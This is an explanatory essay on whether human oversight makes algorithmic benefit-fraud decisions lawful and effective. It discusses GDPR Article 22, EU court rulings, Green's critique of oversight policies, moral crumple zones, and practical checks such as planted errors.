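Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision, but they come with safeguards. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers the decision depends on whether the caseworker's click is enough to make it no longer "solely" automated.

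Clicking to approve a decision probably doesn't count as oversight on its own. Green (2021) quotes European guidance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's data protection regulator has warned that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human "rubberstamped" it. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, reports that a conference speaker warned of a "human in the loophole", where people appear to decide but always follow the computer.

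The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to answer for the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

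If an outside company scored the claims and the office nearly always followed the scores, the fraud program would closely resemble the scoring in the SCHUFA case. The comparison is weaker if the office runs the program itself, because the office would then hold all the information and bear all the responsibility. The court also didn't specify how often a user must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

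A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had actually used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

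By that standard, the office might satisfy the warehouse worker by telling him that his score would have been 0.57, below the threshold, if his payslip had been on file. Sending him the equation for log-odds would not be enough.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The fraud score is a clear example of profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But people still have the right to be told about a significant automated decision, to comment on it, to contest it and to have a human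 intervene.

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, because a careful caseworker and a careless one can confirm the same share of flags. It matters more whether she looked at evidence beyond the score and whether she could have overturned the flag.

The caseworker who handled the warehouse worker's flag reflectively, by working out his paydays, clearly made a human decision. The one who confirmed it after a minute is a borderline case. The office could argue that she made the decision herself, because she opened the file and could have overturned the flag, but she looked only for support for the score. If she had confirmed the flag without opening the file, the office would have had almost no basis for that argument.

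Because the safeguards cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, an office can avoid them by adding a person to the process. Green warns that this rewards superficial oversight. Article 86 weakens that incentive, since the claimant keeps the right to an explanation even if the office adds a reviewer.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green thinks the problem goes deeper than token reviewers. His argument has five steps:

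1. Governments permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if overseers can tell which outputs are wrong and override those.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore offer little protection, yet they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable.
5. When an algorithm does harm, its supplier and the agency that bought it can blame the person who approved the output.

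The first step is based on a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

For the third step, Green draws on research into automation bias and on studies of police and judges. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also argues that a right to human review after the event helps few people, because they must know about the right, request the review and live with the harm in the meantime.

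In two American examples of the fourth step, officials defended a tool partly by pointing to the people who used it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that the COMPAS risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, as long as they exercised discretion. Allegheny County wrote that its child-welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", given its workers' willingness to use their own discretion.

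### The moral crumple zone

Green's fifth step puts the overseer in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

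One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the machinery had sent the signal to close it. The operators received much of the blame.

If a newspaper discovered that the office had wrongly stopped the warehouse worker's payments, the record would show that the caseworker pressed "confirm", but not the scanner that loses payslips, the supplier who gave a missing payslip a weight of 1.2, or the manager who set the threshold. The term applies, though, only if she is blamed for more than she controlled. If she had the payroll record in front of her and plenty of time to read it, some of the blame would be fair.

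Overseers with little control may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash, though other people might still have blamed them. Caseworkers whose office gives them no real choice may likewise be blamed for decisions they never felt were theirs.

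### Proof before deployment

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to governments banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. It has two stages. An agency would first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval.

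The closest provision in the AI Act is Article 27, which will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They will have to describe their oversight arrangements and notify a regulator, but they won't have to show that the arrangements work or put them to a vote. The Omnibus has postponed this duty as well.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. The Allegheny screeners often resisted scores that were too low, and one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm. These results weaken Green's third step as a general claim, but they strengthen the case for his remedy. If success depends on the workplace, an office can't assume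 its own oversight works and has to test it.

It is harder to decide what the office should compare the results with. Suppose that out of 1,000 honest claimants, caseworkers working without the program would wrongly stop payments to 50, the program alone to 30, and the two together to 40. The new arrangement is better than the old one, but the caseworkers' oversight makes the results worse than the program's alone. Green's rule would apparently forbid the new arrangement because the oversight doesn't work, and the office would go back to wrongly stopping payments to 50 claimants. The better rule is probably to compare every available arrangement, including the existing one, which nobody ever had to justify with evidence.

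There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Green accepts that a person is needed for decisions that require ethical judgement or attention to someone's circumstances. A claimant may reasonably want to explain himself to somebody who can change the decision, even if this doesn't lower the error rate. A test before deployment can also go out of date. If the office had tested its caseworkers before the scanner broke, it would have to test them again because the results would no longer apply to their work.

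### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet:

- **Causal power:** She can change the outcome. The caseworker has an "overturn" button, but it would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option if her supervisor reinstated every flag she overturned.
- **Epistemic access:** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what to do about it. The caseworker needs the payroll record, and she needs to know about four-weekly pay and the scanner.
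- **Self-control:** She can choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention. If a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks self-control through no fault of her own.
- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risk. A caseworker who mainly wants to clear her queue does not meet this condition.

They argue that someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This helps address the problem of the moral crumple zone. If the office gives the caseworker no access to payroll records, it can't fairly blame her for missing the second payday, and for the same reason it can't rely on her as a safeguard.

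The conditions come from philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues accept that words like "sufficient" make the conditions vague. The conditions are most useful for working out why oversight failed. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, for example, could overrule the failing AI and presumably wanted to get the diagnoses right, but they didn't know how inaccurate it had become.

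Sterz and colleagues also use the conditions to find gaps in the AI Act. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but barely addresses intentions. It requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which is where the scanner causes the trouble. Article 26 will partly fill this gap by making deployers responsible for the relevance of any input data they control.

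### Checks an organisation can run

The office can turn these conditions into checks without waiting for 2027 or 2030. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Check | How the benefits office could run it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Measure how long a proper check takes and limit the daily flags accordingly | Too little time can clearly prevent checking, but the physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay recordings freely and still gave way |
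| Authority to overturn without penalty | Require the same written reason for either decision, and count how often supervisors reverse overturned flags | Field studies suggest that bail judges and immigration officers respond to such pressures; direct trials of removing them are lacking |
| Planted errors | Mix old claims with known answers into the queue | Some support for training people on errors, though results vary |
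| Records of overrides | Log each decision and its reason, and investigate a random sample of both confirmed and overturned flags | Such records made the Allegheny and bail studies possible; keeping them may not improve decisions by itself |
| Rotation | Alternate between flagged claims and files without a score | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because attention and skill fade; nobody has shown that it improves oversight of AI |

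If a proper check takes 15 minutes on average, the caseworker can manage only 28 flags in a seven-hour day instead of 40, so the office must hire more people, raise the threshold or let the program handle the clear cases alone. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that pass a case to a person only if the system can't narrow it down to one answer. But every flag that the program confirmed alone would be a solely automated decision, with all the legal consequences.

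Giving caseworkers the power to overturn flags doesn't help much if using it is unpleasant. Sterz and colleagues note that making people answer for their decisions can make them more attentive, but can also discourage overrides if only overrides require a report. Asking for one sentence whether the caseworker accepts or overturns the flag would remove this difference. Caseworkers' intentions are harder to check, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that good intentions could be more likely if the job is more motivating and satisfying.

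Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether oversight works. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Sterz and colleagues cite research on industrial process control to support training people on a system's errors, but note that the benefits of training are inconsistent. The office should use closed cases so that no family loses money, and include correct flags as well as wrong ones so that a caseworker can't get a perfect result by overturning everything.

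The office also needs enough planted errors. If the caseworker sees 20 wrong flags in a month and catches 12, her rate is 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent, which is too wide a range for judging one person. If ten caseworkers together catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent, which is precise enough to judge the arrangement. Staff who know about the test may be more alert than usual, so these figures could be too high.

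If 60 per cent of wrong flags were caught, the other four in ten would still stop a family's payments. The office could respond with more training or more time per case, but it could protect these families more reliably by continuing their payments until an investigator has finished.
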